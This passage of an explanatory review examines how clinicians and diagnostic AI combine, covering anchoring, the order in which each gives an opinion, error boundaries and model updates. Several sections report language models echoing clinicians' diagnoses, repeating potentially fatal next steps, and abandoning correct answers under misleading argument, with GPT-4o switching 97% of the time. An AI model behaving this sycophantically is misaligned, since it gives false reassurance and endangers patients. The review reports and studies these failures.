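*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. In a follow-up, the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

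A trial could test the objection with three groups of doctors. One group would get no suggestion, and the other two would get the same wrong suggestion, attributed to an AI in one group and to a colleague in the other. Suppose doctors score 75% without advice, 60% when the wrong advice is attributed to an AI and 62% when it is attributed to a colleague. Then 13 of the 15 points lost with the AI's advice would be the ordinary effect of plausible misinformation, and only 2 would come from attributing it to an AI. If doctors instead scored 72% with the colleague's advice, 12 of the 15 points would be specific to AI. Qazi and colleagues' trial can't distinguish these possibilities.

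Teaching doctors about AI might help if they defer to machines in particular. But if they defer to any confident, detailed suggestion, they need practice at checking suggestions, whether from people or AI, against the patient's findings.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu prefer a performance-based framework, which judges the pairing by how well doctors diagnose with the AI. Its advantage is that it counts the benefits of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. In the formula, a clinician who keeps only half of her correct diagnoses when the AI disagrees can still be part of a team that does better than she does alone. But overall performance doesn't identify what needs fixing, so a hospital would still need to know her RAIR and RSR. Even if doctors were equally susceptible to mistakes by a colleague and by an AI, the AI's mistakes could do more harm, because one model may advise thousands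 of doctors and a systematic fault can mislead many of them about the same disease.

### Setting aside advice that was right

The doctors in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial and the clinical officers in the second Kenyan trial seem to have left good advice unused, though under-reliance isn't the only possible explanation for either result.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from an experiment first released as a working paper some years ago. This is the study of 227 radiologists in which a classifier outperformed 78% of them but didn't improve their average accuracy. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, and the researchers randomized whether they also saw the classifier's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The radiologists used a slider to report how likely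 each medical condition was. Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference standard.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not measurably improve on average. Access to the clinical history did make them more accurate on average, reducing their error by 4%.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, and ideally combining its output with the radiologists' own estimates would have raised this modestly, to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the classifier lacked, but they did not combine it well with the classifier's output. Seeing that output improved their estimates when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain. It also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists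 who had been confident that a condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The calculation uses odds, the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that he doesn't. In logarithms, their model is

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(own odds)

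The ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. A radiologist whose *b* is smaller than her *d* gives the AI too little weight relative to her own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The AI returns an output that is 16 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If the output were entirely new evidence, it would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 80%. A radiologist with *b* = 0.5 multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, which raises the probability to only 50%. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting the AI's output were her only mistake, the AI would still improve her diagnoses.

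But the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same X-ray. If both responded to the same shadow, part of the AI's output repeats what she already knew. Given what she has seen, the output might be only twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which would raise the probability to 33%. If she treats the AI's evidence as independent and then gives it half its weight, she again arrives at 50%, which is now too high even though she discounted the evidence.

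The model that fitted the radiologists best included both mistakes. This makes the experiment an imperfect example of under-reliance, because telling radiologists to give the AI more weight would help some patients and harm others. Radiologists also need to recognise when the AI's output adds little to what they have already seen.

Low trust doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end of the study, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either, since randomly assigned bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. However, the classifier dates from 2019 and returned only probabilities, so radiologists might respond differently to a newer system.

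### What predicts either mistake

Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment published in 2023 in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one was. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

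| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is with correct advice rather than with no advice, so the drop in accuracy includes the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. The system also made no errors at first and was then wrong on 30% of cases, unlike most products a hospital would buy.

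Yu and colleagues later found no such pattern in data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Axis Imaging News reports that they analysed 140 of the radiologists and found that AI helped some and hurt others. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI didn't reliably predict who would benefit. Radiologists who did poorly without AI didn't consistently gain from it either. More accurate AI output improved radiologists' performance, and poor output reduced it.

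The two results are compatible, because Dratsch and colleagues isolated the response to wrong suggestions, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of good and bad output. Suppose a junior doctor has an RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.4, and a senior doctor has an RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.8. In practice their cells would differ, but if both have the cells of the 1,000-case audit, both teams score 93.3%. The senior doctor resists more bad advice but also turns down more good advice, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would find no effect of seniority.

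Later studies haven't settled how experience affects clinicians' responses to AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, and trainees responded to its mistakes differently from fully trained clinicians. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the benefit of the model did not differ significantly by seniority (*P* = 0.10), but the study had only 42 physicians, none of them junior, and could easily have missed a difference.

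A clinician's confidence seems to matter more consistently. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gained from the AI when they were unsure, and Gor and colleagues found that confirmation can make people keep a wrong answer. In their tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then decided. Overall, they missed 3.9% of opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%. But when one AI system agreed with their wrong first answer, they missed 64.5% of these opportunities, and the most skilled teams were especially prone to this. A doctor who consults two chatbots could make the same mistake if one repeats her error and the other gets the diagnosis right.

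Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In the autism study, clinicians felt somewhat more confident when the AI was switched on, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.058). Their confidence was not related to whether the AI was right.

The kind of difficulty that seems to matter is how hard the advice is to check. The same 2026 review reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Doctors would then be most likely to accept bad advice when they are least able to detect it. A rare disease can be hard to think of but easy to confirm once the AI has named it, if a single blood test settles the question. An AI's claim about a faint shadow on an image may be hard to check even if the disease is common.

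Time pressure is a plausible cause of over-reliance, and Qazi and colleagues' registry entry lists it as one, but they did not test it, since both of their groups had the same 75 minutes. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists spent slightly longer on each patient when they had the AI's output. Neither experiment can show how a full waiting room affects a doctor's reliance on the AI.

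*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. The researchers tried to train a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this strong evidence that the physicians weren't adopting the chatbot's content directly. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look just as similar if the physicians had ignored good advice.

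## Who gives an opinion first

Suppose the doctor treating the 68-year-old man with the fever suspects pneumonia, but a chatbot given the same notes would rank a lung clot as most likely. If she reads its answer before thinking much about the case, she may focus on checking whether he has a clot. If she has already written down "pneumonia", she may look for reasons to dismiss the clot. If she types her suspicion into the chat, the chatbot's answer may support pneumonia and never mention a clot. These are all examples of anchoring, in which a first opinion pulls later judgment towards itself.

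### Four orders of work

The order of work affects which kind of anchoring can occur.

| Order | What happens | Anchoring risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician reads the AI's answer, then forms her own | Her answer moves towards the AI's |
| Clinician first | She records a diagnosis, then consults the AI | She clings to her first answer, and if the AI receives it, the AI's answer moves towards hers |
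| Simultaneous | She gets the case and the AI's output together | Her answer moves towards the AI's, depending on which she reads first |
| Independent, then compared | Each answers from the case alone, and the clinician then sees both answers | The first answers are safe, but she may cling to hers when comparing them |

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has usually formed their own opinion first, so the order is clinician-first. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* cites an Elsevier study that found 20% of clinicians were consulting language models for second opinions in 2025.

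*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's output immediately with showing it only after they had made a provisional decision. Everett and colleagues cite it as evidence that radiologists can anchor on AI output they see first. There is less evidence that doctors cling to their own first diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists this among the untested explanations for Goh and colleagues' null result.

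### A trial of AI first and AI second

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues randomised physicians to two of these orders, using their custom GPT-4 chatbot. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the chatbot at the start and could use its analysis while writing their answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. Everyone had an hour for up to six cases.

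| | Average score | Gain over usual resources, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% | |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. The discussion mentions a median of 89.5%, so the abstract probably rounds the median. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the better comparison. That figure comes from only 30 answers, and it may be slightly low because the chatbot suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

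Scores were 3.0 points higher with AI first than with AI second, but the confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The result therefore makes a very large difference in the overall score unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

No separate group worked without AI. The 75% is the average of the AI-second group's first answers, so their gain includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. The AI-first group's gain is measured against different physicians, who may have been slightly better or worse by chance. Besides the order, the groups also differed in how they got the chatbot's table comparing the two analyses. The AI-second group saw it automatically, except in the 10% of cases where the chatbot failed to produce it,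 while the AI-first group had to ask for it.

The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (1.1 to 16). This lead had little effect on the overall score because these parts account for only 4 of the rubric's 19 points. Most of the other points were for evidence for and against each diagnosis, where the groups scored about the same. The lead is also one of several secondary results, and the analysis treated all cases as independent even though each physician answered several, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

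In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the chatbot and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 fell by one point out of four. In total, the physicians gained 102 points and lost 13. The AI-first physicians wrote nothing down before seeing the chatbot's analysis, so it may have misled them just as often without leaving any record. The 8% is therefore not a reason to prefer AI first.

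The AI-first group also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, though this difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers. When the researchers excluded them, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

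### When it helps to anchor on the AI

The AI-first group may have done better because they adopted more of the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot was better than they were. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI advice is more persuasive when it comes first, but their trial didn't measure this.

Suppose that seeing the AI's answer first makes a clinician adopt it in an extra share *q* of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. She gains *q* × (cases only the AI gets right) and loses *q* × (cases only she gets right). Cases that both get right count equally towards both members' scores, so the net change is

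*q* × (*A* − *H*)

where *A* and *H* are again the accuracy of the AI alone and the clinician alone. In this trial, *A* − *H* was about 12 points. Treating the rubric scores as if they were shares of correct cases, a *q* of 0.25 would give AI first a 3-point lead, even if the physicians were no better at telling good advice from bad.

With an AI that was 12 points less accurate than the physicians, the same tendency would lower their accuracy by 3 points. So the benefit of showing the AI's opinion first in these six vignettes may not apply to a weaker AI, or to kinds of case where the AI does badly.

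The AI-second group may also have received worse advice, because their chatbot had seen their answers.

### How the clinician's answer changes the AI's

Everett and colleagues intended the chatbot's analysis to be independent in both groups, so they instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. But the researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the chatbot's analyses seemed to follow the physicians' own.

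The researchers then sampled 29 of the chatbot's analyses from each group and compared them with diagnoses that AI-second physicians had made for the same cases. The chatbot's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had received only the case, and 48% of the time when it had also received the physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

The instruction to work independently probably failed because of how language models generate text. A person can finish her own analysis before reading a colleague's note, but when a model receives the physician's answers along with the case, they can influence every word it writes. A more reliable way to get an independent answer is to give the model only the case, save its response, and then add the physician's diagnoses.

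The sample covered only two vignettes, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the transcripts. However, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found an even larger effect across all six vignettes when they gave physicians' answers from the same trial to GPT-4o. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8.3% of runs when the model received only the case and in 79.4% when it also received the physician's answers.

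They call this content steering: a clinician's diagnoses or next steps appear in the model's answer when the model would not have produced them alone. It is harder to notice than flattery. A doctor can see that a chatbot is agreeing with her when it writes "great idea", but if it presents her own diagnosis as the result of its analysis, she may think she has an independent second opinion.

### Good and bad input

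Lopez and colleagues then tested whether steering makes the model's answers better or worse. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 variants, most of which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant worked on each case 20 times under three conditions:

- The model received only the case.
- It also received expert input, a list of diagnoses that included the correct one, with suitable next steps.
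- It also received misleading input. The researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 model variants improved. Misleading input lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 variants. GPT-4o lost the most, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

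Because the expert list contained the answer, a model could improve simply by copying it, so the averages may exaggerate how far the benefits of clinician input outweigh its harms. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The difference matters a great deal to a doctor, because she gains no new information when the model repeats a diagnosis she typed in herself.

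Suppose a clinician's own list includes the correct diagnosis in 60 cases out of 100, and the AI working alone includes it 75% of the time, whether or not she has thought of it. The AI then supplies the correct diagnosis in 30 of the 40 cases she missed. Now suppose she enters her list first and the AI's performance changes by the average amounts in the study. The AI then includes the correct diagnosis in 95.4% of the 60 cases where she had it and 69.6% of the 40 where she didn't, or about 85 of the 100 cases.

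The AI now appears 10 points more accurate, but it supplies the missing diagnosis in 28 cases instead of 30. If its performance fell by as much as GPT-4o's on the 40 cases, it would supply the diagnosis in only 18. Its errors have become less independent of the doctor's. A hospital that measured the AI's accuracy after doctors had entered their own diagnoses could mistake this change for an improvement.

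Copying can sometimes be useful. Expert input also made all 21 variants more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, which could help a doctor who had listed that diagnosis but doubted it. Misleading input made 13 of the variants less likely to rank it first.

In a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, Lam and colleagues (2025) also found that models benefit from physicians' ideas. Resident physicians became more accurate after seeing a list of diagnoses from OpenAI's o1. When the researchers gave the physicians' lists to the models, pooled lists from several physicians consistently made the models more accurate, but a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

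This fits the results of Lopez and colleagues, since a pooled list is more likely to contain the correct diagnosis for the model to use. But in a clinician-AI team, the model gets only one physician's list. The residents' gain, like the AI-second group's, comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness.

### Harmful suggestions and a cheap remedy

A model can also repeat a clinician's bad plan. The misleading input contained 246 next steps that clinicians judged potentially harmful. For each model variant, Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these steps it repeated at least once in 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%.

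Most variants didn't repeat the most dangerous steps consistently. When the researchers kept only next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful next steps from the expert input. It requires running the model many times for each patient, which costs money and may take longer.

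A simpler remedy is for the clinician to tell the model that she isn't sure. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the input for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The statement restored the accuracy that all three had lost with misleading input. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, included the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of runs when working alone, 67.3% with misleading input, and 73.0% with misleading input and the statement of doubt.

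The statement didn't reduce the benefit of expert input, so a hospital's software could add it to every query, including those where the clinician doesn't know she is wrong. But it did little to make GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash rank the correct diagnosis first. Neither it nor two similar prompts reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these steps without any of the three prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one of them.

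These experiments were simulations in which no doctor read the models' answers, so they show how input changes the AI's advice but not what happens to the final diagnosis. The models were current around the end of 2025, and they differed so much from one another that it is risky to assume their successors behave the same way.

### Arguing with the model

The effect of a first opinion also depends on what happens when the clinician and the AI disagree. Lopez and colleagues had the models choose a final diagnosis and then presented a clinician's argument for a different one. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The table shows how often the models switched.

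| Model | Switched when wrong, after a correct argument | Switched when right, after a misleading argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

When GPT-4o switches to a doctor's view, its agreement is almost no evidence that she is right, because it switches nearly as often when she is wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to switch when the doctor was right as when she was wrong, so its agreement is some evidence in her favour. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments, so a doctor with the right diagnosis would usually fail to change its answer and might begin to doubt herself.

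Whether the clinician gives reasons can also matter, but the effect differs between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9% of runs) than when the clinician didn't (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, but they didn't test this explanation.

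### Working in turn or side by side

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for clinicians to work with PULSE, a medical language model that also searches the research literature, on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. In the serial group, five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. In the concurrent group, three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

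Accuracy was similar across the groups. The serial physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 47.6–56.1% of cases, the concurrent specialists in 45.1–59.8%, and the residents in 48.8–62.2%. PULSE alone did so in 57.3%, and the best resident outperformed it by only four of the 82 cases.

The groups differed more in how closely they followed PULSE. The correlation between PULSE's first-ranked diagnoses and the physicians' was 0.72–0.88 in the serial group and 0.29–0.75 in the concurrent group. If people anchored on whatever they saw first, the concurrent group would have had the higher correlation. Their greater independence let the concurrent physicians avoid some of PULSE's errors, but they also missed more of its correct answers. They were right in 3.7–17.1% of cases where PULSE was wrong, and wrong in 7.3–24.4% of cases where it was right.

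Huang and colleagues suggest that PULSE's output strongly influenced physicians who had already settled on a diagnosis, while the others treated it as one more source of information. Or the serial physicians may have relied on it heavily because their second attempt was to review its output. They also had good reason to rely on it, since junior specialists working alone were right in only about a third of cases.

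One group had five people and the other had six, and they were apparently not assigned at random, so the difference could also come from the individuals. The study therefore doesn't establish that clinician-first work leads to more copying, but it is a reason not to assume that a doctor who writes down her own diagnosis will then resist the AI's.

### Whether to commit to a diagnosis first

The main argument for having doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's is that it preserves an independent opinion. If a doctor and an AI both arrive at pneumonia from the case alone, their agreement is better evidence than if one had seen the other's answer. The hospital also needs the written diagnosis to calculate how often the doctor accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

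The evidence on accuracy leans the other way. Liu and colleagues found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI first also did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, and this order was close to simultaneous work because the physicians could use the chatbot from the start. Neither result is strong, since Liu and colleagues compared different studies and the trial's overall difference was not significant. AI first may also have looked better in the trial because the chatbot was more accurate than the physicians, or because the AI-second physicians' own answers had made its advice worse.

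A trial could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third group, in which physicians write their diagnoses first but the AI sees only the case. If this group did as well as the AI-first group, the problem would be showing the AI the physician's answers. If it did no better than the AI-second group, the likelier problem would be that physicians cling to their own diagnoses. Committing first is meant to protect physicians when the AI is wrong, and the trial could test whether it does by planting errors in some of the AI's answers.

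Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" order for models that readily adopt the clinician's view. Their concern is what the model sees, so the doctor can still decide on a diagnosis first. She can write it in the patient's record, give the model only the case, and compare the two answers before showing the model hers. For models that rarely change their answers, Lopez and colleagues suggest that clinicians treat the output as a separate second opinion and not try to discuss it.

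This independent order guards against most of the anchoring described here, though the doctor may still stick with her first answer when she compares the two. It also takes longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the AI-second instructions spent about a minute and a half more on each case than those who had the AI first.

Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how accurate the doctor and the AI each are on the kind of case in front of her. If the AI is much more accurate, looking at its answer straight away will probably do her diagnoses little harm on average. If they are about equally accurate, *A* − *H* is close to zero, and she gains nothing by moving towards the AI's answers indiscriminately. The team can then improve only if she can tell which of them is right, and making her own diagnosis first gives her something to check the AI's answer against.

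## Knowing where the AI goes wrong

A doctor can check an AI's answer more effectively if she knows what kinds of mistakes the AI makes. Before she starts using it, the hospital can tell her its error rates, describe its weak spots or have her practise on cases where it fails. During a case, the software can show a confidence level for its answer, or whether it gives the same answer when run again. Afterwards, a biopsy or a blood culture may show whether the answer was right.

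The easiest information to give a clinician about an AI's errors is its overall error rate. But if she knows only that the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she can't tell whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term error boundary for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. People who work with an AI form their own idea of where this line runs. If that idea is mistaken, they accept some bad advice and reject some good advice.

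Imagine two AIs that each read 1,000 chest X-rays and get 900 right. The predictable AI fails on all 100 images taken with a portable machine at the bedside, and on no others. The unpredictable AI makes 100 errors with no visible pattern. A radiologist working alone is right 80% of the time on both portable and standard images.

With the predictable AI, she can accept its answers on the 900 standard images and read the portable ones herself, which gives 900 + 80 = 980 correct. With the unpredictable AI, she doesn't know which images to take over. If she takes over 100 at random, she replaces about 90 correct answers with 80, and the total falls to about 890. Her best policy is to accept every answer, which gives 900 correct. The two AIs are equally accurate, but the team's accuracy is 8 percentage points higher with the predictable one.

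Even with the unpredictable AI, she might catch a mistake from something particular to the patient, such as a blood test that rules out the AI's diagnosis. Real weak spots are also rarely so clear-cut. Suppose an AI gets 85 of the 100 portable images right (85%) and 815 of the 900 standard ones (91%). Portable images are its weak spot, but if she took them over and got 80 right, the total would drop from 900 to 895. Overruling an AI throughout a weak spot helps only if the clinician is more accurate there than the AI, so she needs to know her own accuracy on those cases too.

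### Learning the boundary by trial and error

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn an error boundary from experience by having online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had generated the correct labels at random, so the workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could only learn to predict when Marvin would be wrong.

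Workers earned more when the boundary was simple. For example, they did better when Marvin failed only on red squares than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They did worse as the number of visible features increased, because more rules could explain each mistake. Learning the boundary could be slow. In one case, Marvin failed on small circles, but a worker who lost money on a red one avoided only small red circles and went on to lose money on blue ones. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

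Workers found irregular errors harder to learn. The share who chose correctly still rose over time when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak spot and never elsewhere. But it stayed close to half when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects in the weak spot and 15% of all others. Diagnostic AI is probably more like the last version, since it can fail on apparently ordinary cases and get some difficult ones right.

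The experiments were small, with 25 workers per condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really trying. Dropping them may make people look like better learners than they are. The workers also found out after every object whether they had been right, which few doctors do.

Diagnostic AI may also make errors too rarely for doctors to learn much from them. An AI that is wrong in one case in five makes about nine errors in 45 cases, but one that is wrong in one case in 50 takes about 450 cases to make nine, so doctors need longer to learn where a better AI fails. Doctors can also use their medical knowledge to guess which cases are hard, while the game deliberately excluded such knowledge. It is unclear how much this helps, because researchers have seldom compared different patterns of AI errors, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out.

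### When an update moves the boundary

What a doctor has learned about an AI may stop being true when the developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, a doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it with them.

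They measure this with a compatibility score:

*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 cases in 100 and the new one on 85. With a score of 1, the new version keeps all 80 correct answers and adds five. With a score of 0.9, it keeps 72 of them and corrects 13 of the old version's 20 errors. Its accuracy is 85% either way, but with the lower score, eight of its 15 errors are on cases the old version got right, where users had reason to trust the AI.

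In another round of the game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares, for example, instead of all blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they earned less than workers whose Marvin was never updated. Their performance levelled off again once they had learned where the new version failed, so it might have earned them more over a longer period, but doctors in a hospital would be learning this on real patients.

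Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary training doesn't prevent this. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000, for three tasks that included predicting deaths in hospital. On that task, one type of classifier improved its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77, but the successor was wrong on 60% of the cases the original had got right (a compatibility score of 0.40). The scores for the other tasks and classifier types ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. An original trained on only 200 examples is unusually weak, so a routine update may be less disruptive.

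Their remedy is to train the new version to minimise *L* + *λD* instead of the ordinary loss *L*. *D* is the loss on only the examples that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how heavily new errors count. With a small *λ*, compatibility improved and accuracy fell only slightly, while a large *λ* made the new version noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, and the gains differed widely between them.

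A hospital that rents a commercial language model usually can't retrain it in this way. But before switching versions, it could run a fixed set of past cases through the old and new ones and tell its doctors which kinds of case the new version has started to get wrong.

### Telling clinicians beforehand

Onboarding means introducing people to an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. For "Hello AI" (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's readings of prostate tissue. Besides the reasons for each reading, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's general strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do best, and how its standards compared with their own, much as they would with a colleague. The study didn't test whether this information would make their diagnoses more accurate.

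*Do as AI say*, a study of how advice affects physicians' decisions, proposes letting clinicians practise on a library of cases chosen to show what a system does well and badly, but it describes the best form of such training as an open question. Another option is to give clinicians behavior descriptions, the term *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses for statements of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. A radiologist might learn that a classifier often misses collapsed lungs on portable X-rays.

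In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues tried to automate both finding an AI's weak spots and teaching people about them. Their software grouped the kinds of cases the AI tended to get wrong and described each group in words. People then studied the descriptions and practised. This made them more accurate at classifying certain pictures with an image model's help, but it did not help those who answered exam questions with GPT-3.5.

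Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the failure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first used two measures to check whether GPT-3.5's errors had patterns worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose an AI gets 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 20 of those errors are among the 60 patients with a rash. The pattern "patients with a rash" has a coverage of 20/60, or 33%, and an error ratio of 20/40, or 0.5. A vague pattern such as "complicated cases" might cover most of the errors but also include so many correct answers that a warning about it would be useless.

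Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. On health questions from a standard set of exams, two subjects met this threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 36.7% of its errors. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. There may therefore be less to teach about better models.

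They then tested whether software could find these known patterns. One method that prompted a language model to describe the failures came close, but the method Mozannar and colleagues had used did not. The participants in the earlier experiment may therefore have studied poor descriptions of the AI's failures.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned how to measure whether the teaching works. In their user study, teaching people the model's failure patterns helped them predict when it would fail, but showed no benefit in the combined accuracy of people and model. Someone can recognise that a model is bad at a certain kind of algebra and still be unable to solve the problem. The researchers therefore recommend judging the teaching by how well people predict the model's failures.

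That is a sensible way to test whether people understood the lesson, but a patient benefits only if the diagnosis improves. A doctor who knows that the AI is unreliable on rashes can call a dermatologist or order a biopsy, which people answering exam questions couldn't do. But with an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is still right for two-thirds of patients with a rash, so never using it for them would help only if she, or whoever she calls, were right more often.

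### Confidence in the case at hand

A warning about a type of case is less precise than a warning about the case itself. Many AI systems can attach a confidence level to each answer. These levels are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

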